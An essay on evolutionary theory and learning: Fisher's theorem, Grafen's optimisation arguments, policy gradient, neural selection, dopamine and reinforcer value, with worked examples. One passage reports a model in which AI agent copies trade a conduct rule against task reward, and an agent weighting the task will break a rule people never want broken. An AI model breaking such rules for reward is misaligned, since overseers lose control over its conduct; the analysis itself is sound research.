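In the donation game with 90 per cent cooperators, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Everyone's payoff also falls at a rate of 0.27, because there are fewer cooperators to provide benefits, so the total is 0.09 − 0.27 = −0.18. The two numbers are the same for the pair of learners, except that the second comes from the partner's learning instead of the changing population.

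In sexual species, parents pass on genes, not whole genotypes. Fisher therefore gave each gene an average effect, which is roughly how much one extra copy would change the fitness of an individual picked at random. The variance in his theorem is the part of the variance in fitness that the sum of these effects accounts for. In 1972 George Price proposed the reading that theorists now generally accept, in which the theorem gives the change in mean fitness that would occur if gene frequencies changed as they actually do but the average effects stayed the same. Read this way, the theorem is exactly true under very weak assumptions. Fisher himself did not expect mean fitness always to rise. Grafen (2020) points out in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* that, ten pages after the theorem, Fisher subtracted one term for a deteriorating environment and another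 for crowding.

Theorists still disagree about whether this partial change is the part that natural selection causes. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, explains why Fisher might have thought it is. Mating and recombination reshuffle genes without changing how common each gene is, so the change in gene frequencies is what selection directly passes on. Frank compares this to gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in a network according to the effect that changing it would have if the other weights stayed fixed.

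In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch objects that selection often alters the average effects too, by changing gene frequencies. In the donation game, selection removes the cooperators, and their loss lowers everyone's payoff. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment, if "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that we learn nothing from this about cases where selection cannot act without changing that environment. Frank thinks both views are worth understanding. Neither view supports the idea that mean fitness always rises.

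### Individuals that act as if maximising

The biologist Alan Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, argues that mean fitness is irrelevant to what biologists mean when they call a trait optimal. They are comparing the forms one animal's body or behaviour could take, such as more or less spherical eyes, not the mixtures of genotypes a population could contain. In the donation game, a defector at the end of the process gets 2 and would get only 1 by cooperating, so every individual is doing as well as it can, given what the others do, even though the average is at its lowest. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, agree that the two kinds of maximisation are independent, and add that mean fitness can also be at its highest while some individuals would do better in a different equilibrium.

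Grafen states an optimisation problem and then proves that it corresponds to facts about genes. The problem consists of a set of phenotypes that an individual could have and a quantity to maximise, in the simplest case its number of offspring, counted as successful gametes (the sperm or eggs that end up in offspring). He defines "no scope for selection" to mean that no possible gene would change in frequency, and "no potential for selection" to mean that no alternative phenotype in the set would spread if one individual adopted it. Both conditions hold if and only if every individual has a phenotype that solves the problem.

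The proof uses an imaginary gene carried only by the more successful individuals. If some individuals had more offspring than others, this gene would spread, so everyone must be equally successful when there is no scope for selection. If no alternative phenotype would spread either, that shared level of success is the highest available. The proof assumes that parents transmit their genes without bias, and it leaves out mutation.

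Grafen had already extended the argument to social behaviour in 2006, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise. If partners in the donation game were full siblings, cooperating would change inclusive fitness by −1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5, so selection would favour cooperation. This is the same calculation as for the mouse that gives up a pup.

### The objections of Birch and Okasha

Birch's main objection is that Grafen's two conditions can hold in a population that is not stable. Suppose the best phenotype requires two versions of a gene, A and B. If every individual is AB, they all have the best phenotype and both conditions hold. But after one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring are AA and a quarter are BB, so half of the offspring lack the best phenotype.

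A population can also be stable when the conditions fail. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist the disease, while people with two copies develop anaemia. The gene settles at an intermediate frequency, and many people lack the best phenotype. By Grafen's definition there is still scope for selection, because an imaginary gene that gave resistance without anaemia would spread, but the population stays where it is because it has no such gene.

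Grafen himself points out such cases and calls them exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte ask what justifies calling them that. His proofs would be just as valid in a world where genetic constraints were everywhere and most organisms were badly designed. So the proofs can't justify the working assumption of many ecologists that animals behave as if maximising fitness. The success of research that relies on this assumption might justify it empirically.

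New mutations may eventually bring a population to an optimum. Peter Hammerstein has compared an evolving population to a streetcar. It halts at temporary stops that depend on the population's genetics, and a new mutation gets it moving again. At the final stop, no individual could do better by behaving differently. Birch accepts that this could happen, but only if the environment stays the same for long enough and suitable mutations occur. Some populations have no final stop. When three types beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, each spreads in turn without bringing the population closer to an optimum.

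The two sides are now closer than this history suggests. Levin and Grafen, in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, adopt Birch's proposal to concede the technical difficulties but keep inclusive fitness as a guide to research. Birch also recommends that when a trait is close to the best available, biologists ask which special conditions in the species' past made that possible. This seems right, and it makes optimal design something to test trait by trait instead of a general law.

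### When policy gradient climbs expected reward

It is easier to say when the average rises for a single reward learner, because it has no genetics to complicate the result. If the rewards are fixed and the learner follows the replicator equation, its expected reward increases at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards, weighted by how often it picks each option, so Fisher's theorem holds exactly. In the earlier example of three options with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 4, that rate is about 2.40. For the ordinary softmax gradient, the rate is the sum, over all options, of the square of the option's probability times its advantage (p × A)², or about 0.71. Expected reward therefore rises more slowly, but it still rises even though this rule temporarily makes a below-average option more common.

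These figures depend on three conditions. The rewards for each option must stay the same while the learner learns, which fails in the donation game because the partner is learning too. The update must follow the true gradient, but a learner that estimates the gradient from a few samples can follow it only on average. The steps must also be small, because a gradient describes the slope only at the learner's current position. Even when all three conditions hold, a neural network can settle on a policy that no small change would improve, although a better one exists. We can therefore be more confident about the direction of policy gradient learning than about where it ends.

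### Long-run growth and expected reward

Selection can also favour a different quantity from the one that learning increases. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, consider individuals who each make one choice in their lives, between A and B. Suppose A is the correct choice for everyone in 70 per cent of generations, and B is the correct choice for everyone in the other 30 per cent. Individuals who choose correctly leave three offspring and the rest leave none. Each lineage inherits a fixed probability f of choosing A.

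A large lineage multiplies by 3f in a generation when A pays and by 3(1 − f) when B does. Because these factors multiply over time, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

growth rate = log 3 + 0.7 log f + 0.3 log(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.7/f = 0.3/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.7.

| Probability of choosing A | Chance that an individual reproduces | Long-run growth factor per generation |
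|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 70% | 0 (extinction) |

Always choosing A gives each individual the best chance of reproducing and the lineage the largest expected size. After ten generations, that expected size is about 1,668 times the starting size. But this average combines a 2.8 per cent chance that the lineage grows 59,049-fold with a 97.2 per cent chance that it goes extinct.

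Brennan and Lo ran a simulation with a 75 per cent chance instead of 70. The lineage that always chose the likelier option grew from 10 individuals to almost 16 million in 13 generations, then died out in the fourteenth. The lineage that chose that option three-quarters of the time had about 31,000 members when the first lineage peaked, but 174 million by generation 25.

The result depends on chance favouring the same choice for everyone in a generation. If each individual's outcome were independent of the others', a large lineage would multiply by 3[0.7f + 0.3(1 − f)] in every generation, and always choosing A would be best. The result also depends on how many offspring a wrong choice leaves. By the same calculation, if a wrong choice left one offspring instead of none, the best probability of choosing A would be 0.9. If it left two, always choosing A would be best.

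Brennan and Lo call this behaviour a primitive version of altruism, since individuals give up some of their own chance of reproducing. Grafen's work suggests another interpretation, since it shows that when success depends on chance, the quantity to maximise is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population average at the time. If 90 per cent of a population chooses A, an individual who chooses A has an expected relative success of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, while one who chooses B has 0.3/0.1, or 3. When 70 per cent choose A, both figures are 1, so no individual could do better by switching, and on this measure none is making a sacrifice.

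Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the model to copies of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In their example, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in the rest. A lineage grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task, although each copy then earns a reward only 68 per cent of the time. A lineage that always chooses the task lasts five generations on average, but it outgrows all the others in a test environment that rewards only task completion.

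This applies to AI agents only to the extent that developers or customers discard every copy that makes the wrong choice and the copies share the same luck. If each generation has a fixed one-half chance of shared rather than individual luck, Brennan and colleagues put the best proportion choosing the task at 88 per cent. Policy gradient differs because a reward of zero does not eliminate an option at once, the way zero offspring eliminates a type. A learner that earns 0.7 on average from A and 0.3 from B therefore ends up always choosing A.

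### Whether one reward is enough

No reward for individual choices would make the 70:30 mixture uniquely best. Whatever rewards a designer assigns to A and B, the expected reward is linear in f, so it is highest at f = 0 or f = 1, or is the same for every f. This does not rule out scalar reward in general, because a designer could instead reward the whole lineage with the logarithm of its growth, which is also a single number.

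The reward hypothesis claims that maximising one scalar reward can express any goal. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that the hypothesis holds when preferences satisfy five axioms. Goals that involve attitudes to risk can violate these axioms, as can choices between things a person finds impossible to compare.

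*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* then uses fitness to argue that the choice between one reward and many is a false one. Animals fly, see and hear, yet evolution had no separate target for each ability, only the requirement that an animal survive long enough to reproduce. The paper proposes that a search can satisfy many objectives without maximising any of them if it keeps generating novelty and discards only what fails some minimal test.

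This argument against scalar reward is weaker than it looks. The result of a pass-or-fail test is a single number, 1 or 0, so the example could equally show how much one number can achieve. Natural selection also continues among the survivors, since those that leave more offspring become more common. The argument is more convincing about variety, which a population has and a single learner may lack.

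A more practical objection is that someone has to write the reward. Brennan and colleagues describe an exchange in which Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that scalar reward is a sufficient basis for intelligence, and Vamplew and colleagues answered in 2022 that specifying such a reward may require knowing the right trade-offs in advance. In Brennan and colleagues' own model, an agent that adds up task and conduct with fixed weights, and gives the task any positive weight, will break a rule that people never want broken if the task is valuable enough. The designer of a reward function has to choose these weights. Natural selection trades off an animal's eyesight against its flight without anyone setting weights, because both affect the same count of descendants.

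## Whether reward can be the fitness function of selection inside a brain

A horse breeder can use speed as a fitness function, and reward might play a similar role inside the brain. The argument is that some patterns of connection and activity in a brain last longer or produce more copies than others, and that reward is their fitness function because it determines which ones do.

In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that all adaptive improvement comes from generating variants and testing them. On this view, learning in any brain would be a form of selection. Godfrey-Smith offers classical conditioning as a counterexample. Pavlov's dogs regularly heard a bell before food arrived, and they came to respond to the bell as they did to the food. They learned that one event predicted another, without trying out several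 behaviours and keeping the one that was rewarded. Even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn this way, while researchers have found trial-and-error learning in fewer kinds of animal. Experiments often can't separate the two, because an animal that repeats a rewarded action may simply have learned that the action predicts food. Still, if learning can happen without testing variants, we need evidence from the brain itself before calling a particular case selection.

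### Competition between synapses

In 1973 the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and his colleagues proposed that a developing brain grows more connections than it needs, then keeps the ones that activity stabilises and loses the rest. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, reviews the evidence, much of it from kittens. In a normal cat, about 80 per cent of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. After David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of kittens for the first few months of life, the vast majority of these cells responded only to the uncovered eye.

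The open eye's connections seem to have driven out those of the covered eye. Disuse alone doesn't explain the change, because kittens raised in complete darkness kept nearly the normal proportion of cells that respond to both eyes. The two eyes' connections may compete for a growth factor that the target cells produce. When experimenters supplied extra growth factor, the cortex did not develop its usual bands of cells favouring one eye, and when they took it away, connections from both eyes decayed.

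Whole neurons may compete too. In chick embryos, a few neurons connect to the wrong eye, and 80 to 90 per cent of them die early in development. But brains also build connections in response to activity, which neuroscientists call neural construction. In kittens with one eye covered, the axons serving the open eye grew longer and more branched than in normal kittens. Garson thinks both processes are well documented and nobody knows which is more common.

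These findings support the first part of the argument, that connections vary and some outlast others, but not the part about reward. Connections from the kittens' open eye outlasted the others because that eye was active, and nobody rewarded the kittens for using it. In the best-documented cases of neural selection, then, something other than reward determines which connections last.

### Edelman's value systems

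Gerald Edelman's theory gives reward a larger role. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) describes selection among groups of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Development produces a varied "primary repertoire" of groups. Experience then strengthens some populations of synapses and weakens others, creating a "secondary repertoire" of groups that are more likely to respond to similar signals later. Edelman states that this process works by amplifying synapses, whereas natural selection works by reproduction.

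Edelman and his colleagues tested the theory with Darwin III, a simulated creature with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. They built in some rules about what was good for it, which Edelman calls values, but did not program it to follow objects or reach for them. One value was that seeing is better than not seeing. Whenever an object strongly stimulated the centre of the eye, the simulation strengthened the synapses that had recently been active, since these might have caused the movement that brought the object into view. With practice, Darwin III learned to track objects and touch them. Without the built-in values, its behaviour never converged.

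Edelman's values are in place before any learning, so they correspond to primary reward, not to the learned estimates called values in reinforcement learning. Darwin III therefore fits the argument about reward very well, but its designers built it to fit. Edelman's evidence from real brains is that neighbouring cells in a cat's visual cortex fire together about 40 times a second while a bar moves in front of the cat. This is some evidence that neuronal groups exist, but it doesn't show whether they compete or whether reward selects among them. Garson knows of no well-documented case of selection among groups.

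### Crick's objection

Francis Crick thought Edelman's comparison with natural selection was poor. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) reviews the dispute. Crick accepted that strengthening a connection is somewhat like multiplying a cell in the immune system, but said that in this sense almost every theory of neural networks is a theory of synaptic selection. He nicknamed Edelman's theory "Neural Edelmanism" because, according to *The Neuronal Replicator Hypothesis*, he could find nothing in it that multiplies and has hereditary variation.

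Garson answers the complaint that the theory is empty by requiring the synapses to form a population, which means that they affect one another's chances of lasting. Suppose one synapse grows stronger because its two neurons often fire together, while a nearby synapse weakens because its neurons don't. If neither synapse affects the other, no selection has taken place.

This rule excludes enough cases to make neural selection worth testing for. But, as Garson acknowledges, it would also exclude a standard case of natural selection, Lewontin's two strains of bacteria with unlimited broth, because the strains don't affect each other.

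### Keeping and copying

Crick's complaint that nothing multiplies is harder to answer. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, agrees that synapses do not reproduce in any obvious sense, but argues that a synapse can still acquire a function by lasting longer than its rivals because of something it does. He takes no position on whether this is natural selection and lists writers on both sides. This kind of persistence would probably count as only part of natural selection, like the deaths from disease in Godfrey-Smith's earlier example.

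Fernando and colleagues use a stricter definition from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who required a unit of evolution to multiply, to produce offspring of its own kind and to vary. Edelman's groups don't meet this definition because they don't multiply. The Price equation describes how they change, but it also describes changes in the pebbles on a beach. Changeux's original theory has a further problem. It describes one long period of growth followed by one of pruning, while evolution goes through many generations. More recent evidence has partly removed this problem. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* points out that brains add and remove synapses throughout life, over hours or days.

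The disagreement matters because copying affects what a search can find. If a brain has only one version of a useful pattern and alters it at random, a bad change can destroy the original. With copies, the original survives while altered versions are tested. A successful version can also replace worse ones, so that there are soon many copies of it from which the next improvement could arise. Fernando and colleagues compare this with the search for useful molecules. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins 100 amino acids long, far too many to make and test. Yet in simulations of RNA, a population of 10,000 molecules typically reaches its target in about 100 generations of mutation and selection.

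Strengthening a synapse doesn't bring these advantages. The neuroscientist Paul Adams suggested that a synapse has replicated once it starts releasing two packets of transmitter instead of one. But the two "copies" remain in the same synapse, so the brain can't alter one and compare it with the other.

### A simulation of patterns that copy themselves

Chrisantha Fernando, Eörs Szathmáry and their colleagues have proposed that brains contain true units of evolution, which they call neuronal replicators. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* describes one possible mechanism, modelled on DNA. Each neuron in one layer connects to a partner in another layer, as bases pair across the two strands of DNA. The second layer then forms the same internal connections as the first. According to *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, no experiment had confirmed the hypothesis by 2015.

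In a simulation published in 2021, the replicators were patterns of activity instead of connections. The simulation used small networks called reservoirs, whose internal connections are random and fixed. Only the connections to the output can learn, and the output is a signal that varies over time. In each generation, the program compared the signals of neighbouring reservoirs, and the reservoir with the highest score became the teacher. Its neighbours then learned to produce its signal instead of their own. The copies were imperfect, and the researchers could add more noise, so the signals varied as if by mutation.

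In one test, each signal stood for a route through ten cities, and shorter routes scored higher. In the run shown, the population found the shortest route after 11 generations. A second test used strings of 20 binary digits in which the effect of each digit depended on several others, so changing one digit at a time often led to a string that no single change could improve. The best score rose in jumps, and the population kept each improvement until a better one appeared.

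The process had an error threshold, as genetic evolution does. Above a certain level of noise, copying errors destroyed improvements faster than selection could preserve them, and scores dropped sharply. When the researchers weakened selection by letting lower-scoring reservoirs sometimes teach, scores declined only gradually.

This simulation meets every condition in the argument, with a score in place of reward. It makes neural evolution more plausible, but it isn't evidence that brains work this way. The program calculated the scores outside the networks, and the researchers only suggest that the brain's reward system might supply them. A brain would also need a way to deliver one circuit's output to another as a target to imitate.

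### How one reward can train many synapses

Even if brains don't copy patterns, reward could still determine which synapses are strengthened. But by the time the mouse tastes the sugar, the neurons that started its run to the spout have stopped firing. Models of reward-modulated plasticity handle this delay with an eligibility trace, a temporary record at each synapse. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse fire close together in time, the synapse stores a trace, which then fades, but does not yet change its strength. If a reward signal arrives before the trace has gone, the synapse's strength changes by the learning rate times the reward times the remaining trace. If the trace fades with a time constant of one second, 37 per cent of it remains after one second and only 5 per cent after three, so later sugar has much less effect.

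The trace doesn't identify the synapses that led to the reward. If the mouse also twitched an ear as it ran, the synapses that caused the twitch have traces too, and the same reward strengthens them.

In 2003 the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung proposed a "hedonistic synapse" that could use randomness to learn from reward. When a nerve impulse reaches a synapse, the synapse sometimes releases transmitter and sometimes fails to. In Seung's model, release becomes more likely if reward follows a release and less likely if reward follows a failure. Punishment has the opposite effects.

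Suppose impulses reach synapses A and B at the same moment on every trial, and each releases transmitter with probability p = 0.5, independently of the other. A release at A makes the mouse run to the spout and earn a reward of 1. A release at B does nothing. Each synapse has a score, like the logits discussed earlier, that sets its release probability. After each trial the score changes by:

0.1 × R × (N − p)

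Here R is the reward, and N is 1 if the synapse released transmitter and 0 if it failed. Four outcomes are equally likely:

| Which synapse releases | Reward | Change in A's score | Change in B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| A only | 1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | +0.025 | 0 |

When both synapses release, the reward raises their scores equally. When only A releases, the reward still comes, and B's score falls by as much as it rises when both release. After 20 trials, A's score has risen by about 0.5, which brings its release probability to about 0.62. B's score doesn't change on average, although chance will typically have moved it up or down by about 0.16.

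The rule can separate A and B only because they sometimes act differently. If B always released on the same trials as A, their scores would rise together indefinitely. If B did the same as A on only 80 per cent of trials, its score would still rise 60 per cent as fast as A's, even though B never caused a reward. Seung's model avoids this because each synapse's failures are independent of what other synapses do.

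The rule works better if it replaces the raw reward R with a prediction error, the reward minus its expected value. The average reward is 0.5, so the prediction error is R − 0.5. A's score then rises by 0.025 on every trial, whether A releases or fails, and B's score drifts less. The advantage is much larger when many synapses contribute to the reward. If the reward is the fraction of 100 synapses that release, each synapse needs about 10,000 trials before its average gain is as large as its random drift. Subtracting the expected reward reduces this to about 100 trials. The number of trials still grows with the number of synapses, so a single global signal would probably be too slow to train a large circuit on its own.

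The average changes in the table equal 0.1 times the covariance between reward and release. Fernando and colleagues describe a result by Yonatan Loewenstein that connects such rules to the replicator equation. Here, a synapse's options are release and failure, and the probability of release follows that equation, with a learning rate that falls as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Fernando and colleagues still classify Seung's model as hill-climbing, not evolution, because it adjusts existing probabilities without copying anything.

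### Recent challenges to the dopamine account

Dopamine is the usual candidate for the global signal, and the 1997 recordings suggest that it carries a prediction error. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues proposed a different theory, ANCCR, in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to the events that came before it. For example, if a tone comes before every drop of sugar but sugar follows only half of the tones, an animal can't reliably predict sugar from the tone, but it can learn by looking back that a tone always came first. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the theory also holds that dopamine signals a causal association instead of a prediction error, and that the memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

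The theories differ over what should happen when an expected reward doesn't arrive. In the standard temporal-difference model of the mouse, the burst at the tone and the dip at the missing sugar both depend on the value of the tone, so they should develop together. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that dopamine responses to the cue appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dips appeared only after about 107. ANCCR predicts a delay of this kind. A modified prediction-error model might also explain it, if animals learn when to expect a reward only after they have learned that it is coming.

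Further evidence comes from the gradual rise in dopamine that sometimes precedes a reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that these ramps depend on the time between trials. A prediction-error model could reproduce this only by assuming that animals discount future rewards less when trials come closer together, and it's unclear why they should.

An experiment by Qian and colleagues favours forward-looking learning. After animals had learned that a cue predicted reward, they received extra rewards, either without warning or announced by a different cue. The unannounced rewards weakened the response to the original cue more. Neither kind of extra reward followed that cue, so if learning relied purely on a backward-looking count, both should have weakened the response equally. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls this conclusion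 premature, because the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent. If so, every announced reward still followed what the animals took to be the same cue, which would have protected what they had learned. This defence of ANCCR relies on an extra assumption, and a test with cues that animals clearly tell apart would be more decisive.

The dopamine signal may not be a single number either. One prediction-error model explains differences between individual dopamine neurons by giving them different discount factors. If that model is right, the same drop of sugar would produce different errors in different neurons, and no single score would apply to the whole brain.

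The argument about selection could still hold if the prediction-error theory is wrong. It needs some signal derived from reward to determine which synapses grow stronger, and dopamine could do this even if it signals something other than prediction error. But if ANCCR is right, dopamine may mark the events whose causes are worth learning, which is less like scoring each pattern.

### A score without offspring

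Reward can be a fitness function inside the brain in the engineer's sense, as it is in Seung's synapses and Darwin III. Whether the result is selection among synapses depends on the rest of the circuit. In the two-synapse example, A can grow stronger without weakening B, so by Garson's rule they are not competing. Many models of the cortex also keep the total strength of a neuron's inputs constant. Under that condition, A could grow stronger only if B weakened, and the same reward would result in selection between them.

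Reward is not fitness in the biologist's sense, because a stronger synapse has no descendants. The two would remain distinct even if brains did copy patterns, because the number of copies a pattern left would also depend on its neighbours' scores. For example, if the reservoirs in the 2021 simulation were in a line, a signal that scored higher than all those nearby would replace both of its neighbours and have three copies in the next generation. The same signal, with the same score, would have none if it sat between two better ones.

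## Reinforcers defined as predictors of fitness

Psychologists have compared learning with natural selection for more than a century, although behaviours have no descendants. Edward Thorndike's law of effect held, roughly, that animals repeat actions that bring satisfaction. Borgstede's *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value* describes the problems that followed. Critics such as John Watson objected that nobody could measure an animal's satisfaction. B. F. Skinner therefore defined a reinforcer by its effect, as an event that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. This works in a laboratory, where an experimenter can deliver sugar and see whether a mouse runs to the spout more often. Elsewhere, researchers often identify the reinforcer only after the behaviour has changed. The law of effect then means only that whatever increases a behaviour increases it, a circularity that Paul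 Meehl discussed in 1950.

To avoid circularity, a theory has to specify in advance which events will reinforce behaviour. The psychologist William Baum used evolution to identify them. He calls events that directly affect survival and reproduction, such as finding food, "phylogenetically important events". Living animals descend mostly from those to which these events mattered, because the others left fewer offspring. Borgstede objects that Baum's account is only qualitative, because it doesn't relate an event's importance to a quantity of fitness.

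### One principle, one process or a misleading analogy

Skinner's *Selection by consequences* (1984, first published in 1981) groups three processes under one causal principle: natural selection, operant conditioning (learning from the consequences of one's own actions) and the evolution of cultures, where the consequences that matter are those for the group. Skinner thought operant conditioning was itself a product of natural selection. He also expected the two to overlap. A species that quickly learns suitable behaviour has less need to inherit it, so learning can replace some instincts.

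J. J McDowell goes further and treats learning and evolution as a single process that repeats at different scales. His computer model represents a population of potential behaviours as strings of binary digits, and the virtual animal performs one of them at each step. If that behaviour earns a reinforcer, similar behaviours are more likely to become parents of the next population. The program then recombines the parents' digits and mutates a few. This gives behaviours the reproduction and inheritance that Crick couldn't find in Edelman's theory, though only inside the program.

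*Monkey See Computer Do* compared McDowell's virtual animals with two rhesus monkeys in a similar environment. The behaviour of both fitted the generalised matching law, with similar parameters. This law relates how an animal divides its behaviour between two options to the reward it gets from each. When the reward schedules changed without warning, the virtual animals adapted faster than the monkeys. Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence that monkeys breed behaviours internally, since other learning rules can produce matching.

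José Burgos rejects the whole approach. In *Selection by consequences, causality and essentialism* (2018), he suggests that its history is worth studying for the same reason as the history of phlogiston, to see where the mistakes began. He had spent about a decade on a version that also covered Pavlovian conditioning, then realised that the neural network model he had helped to build within that version didn't need the approach. He also disputes Skinner's claim that selection replaces the kind of causation found in classical mechanics. The philosopher Elliott Sober has described natural selection as a force that pushes gene frequencies much as Newton's forces push particles.

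Borgstede also reports Burgos's argument that learning need not be treated as a kind of selection, because learning mechanisms are subject to natural selection and this already connects learning with evolution. *Operant Reinforcement and Natural Selection: The Useless Analogy* likewise treats talk of selection in reinforcement as metaphor.

An evolved mechanism can still work by selection, as the immune system does when it selects among cells. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* accepts both that evolution explains why learning exists and that explanations of learned behaviour take the same form as evolutionary ones. Burgos's argument shows that the comparison may be unnecessary, not that it is false. Defenders of the comparison therefore need to show what it explains that an evolved learning mechanism alone would not.

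### Putting the Price equation inside itself

In *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, Borgstede and Eggert (2021) set out to use their multilevel model of behavioural selection to define reinforcers as predictors of fitness. They assign fitness only to individuals, because behaviours don't themselves survive or reproduce.

The model starts from the Price equation. Here bᵢ is the share of its time that animal i spends on some activity, such as feeding at a particular patch:

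w̄ Δb̄ = Covᵢ(wᵢ, bᵢ) + Eᵢ(wᵢ Δbᵢ)

Over a period so short that no animal reproduces, each survivor can count as its own offspring. An animal's fitness, wᵢ, is then its chance of surviving the period, and Δbᵢ is the change in its own behaviour rather than the difference between a parent and its young. Learning therefore belongs to the transmission part of the equation.

The next step applies the Price equation again, to the change within one animal. Its life contains many episodes of the same kind, such as daily trials in an experiment, which j numbers:

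wᵢ Δbᵢ = Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ) + Eⱼ(wᵢⱼ Δbᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ would have to be the fitness of a single episode. But fitness belongs to the whole animal, as *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* (2021) points out, so the model replaces wᵢⱼ with a prediction. Let p be something that predicts fitness, such as the amount of food an animal finds. A regression across the population gives a straight line:

w = β₀ + βp + ε

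The slope β is the extra fitness that goes with one more unit of food, and ε is the error. Borgstede and Eggert put the line's prediction, β₀ + βpᵢⱼ, in place of wᵢⱼ. The constant β₀ drops out because a constant has no covariance with anything, which leaves:

wᵢ Δbᵢ = β Covⱼ(pᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ) + δ

This is the covariance-based law of effect. Borgstede and Eggert call β the reinforcing power of p, and δ is all the change in behaviour that isn't due to selection. In this theory, a reinforcer is anything that predicts fitness and that the animal's behaviour can influence. If β is negative, the event acts as a punishment.

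### Three episodes at a food patch

Suppose an animal spends 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of its time at a patch in three episodes and finds 2, 4 and 9 items of food. The averages are 0.5 and 5. The covariance is the average product of the deviations from them:

[(−0.3)(−3) + (0)(−1) + (0.3)(4)] / 3 = 0.7

Suppose fitness is scaled so that this animal's fitness is 1, δ is zero, and each item of food adds 0.1 to fitness. The change in behaviour is then 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the average share of time at the patch rises from 0.5 to 0.57. If each item were mildly poisonous and subtracted 0.1 instead, the share would fall to 0.43.

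| Episode | Time at patch | Food | Predicted fitness if β = 0.1 | Predicted fitness if β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| New average time | | | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The bottom row shows the average time at the patch, with each episode weighted by its predicted fitness. The animal's later behaviour changes as if each episode had left copies of itself in proportion to its predicted fitness.

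The covariance also equals the variance of the animal's behaviour (0.06) times the slope of food on time (about 11.7 items). If an animal spent exactly half its time at the patch in every episode, its behaviour would have no variance, so selection could not occur however rich the patch was. Selection also stops once extra time brings no extra food. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* gives the example of two patches where food appears at irregular intervals. If both offer the same food, selection stops at the division of time that yields the most, which is also the division the matching law describes.

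Borgstede and Eggert also derive blocking from their multilevel model. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a sound added to it, because the sound doesn't improve the prediction. The temporal-difference update gives the same result and also specifies what changes on each trial. The multilevel model only relates averages over many episodes, and different learning mechanisms could produce the same averages.

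### Populations whose members differ

The 2021 model treats all animals with the same p as identical. In 2024 Borgstede extended it to populations divided into classes, such as by age, sex or habitat. The extension weights each class by its reproductive value, Fisher's measure of how much a member of that class contributes to the future population. To calculate how reinforcing food is for an animal, the model multiplies food's effect on the animal's chance of being in each class next by that class's reproductive value, then adds up the results.

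Suppose adults have a reproductive value of 0.6 and juveniles 0.4. An extra item of food raises a juvenile's chance of becoming an adult by 0.05 and lowers its chance of remaining a juvenile by 0.03. The food's reinforcing power for the juvenile is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.018. If the same item raises an adult's chance of survival by only 0.01, its reinforcing power for the adult is 0.006, a third as much.

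Borgstede concludes that biologists may use models of fitness maximisation to predict what animals learn, as many already do. In the ideal free distribution, for example, animals spread over two patches in the same ratio as the food there. The model assumes that evolution produced this pattern, but biologists often apply it to animals that find their patches by learning.

Borgstede's argument relies heavily on defining the marginal reinforcer value of a behaviour as the fitness an animal gains from doing slightly more of it. Selection by reinforcement stops when this value is zero, so by definition it stops where a little more or less of the behaviour would not raise fitness. That point is the best available only if fitness has a single peak. The result also requires that reinforcers predict fitness correctly and that δ doesn't push behaviour away from the peak. The argument therefore gives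 conditions under which learning would maximise fitness, but doesn't establish that any particular animal meets them.

### Nine pigeons on a foraging board

*Model-based estimates for operant selection* (Borgstede and Anselme, 2024) applied the model to a behavioural experiment for the first time. Nine pigeons searched a board with 60 covered holes. The 30 holes on one side each contained a piece of food, the 30 on the other side were empty, and coloured signs marked the two sides. The paper compared the first and fourth days of training.

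| Behaviour | Day 1 | Day 4 | Observed change | Estimated change due to selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the food side | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 | +0.38 |
| Rate of pecking on the food side | 0.53 | 0.71 | +0.18 | +0.38 |
| Food obtained per peck | 0.07 | 0.13 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

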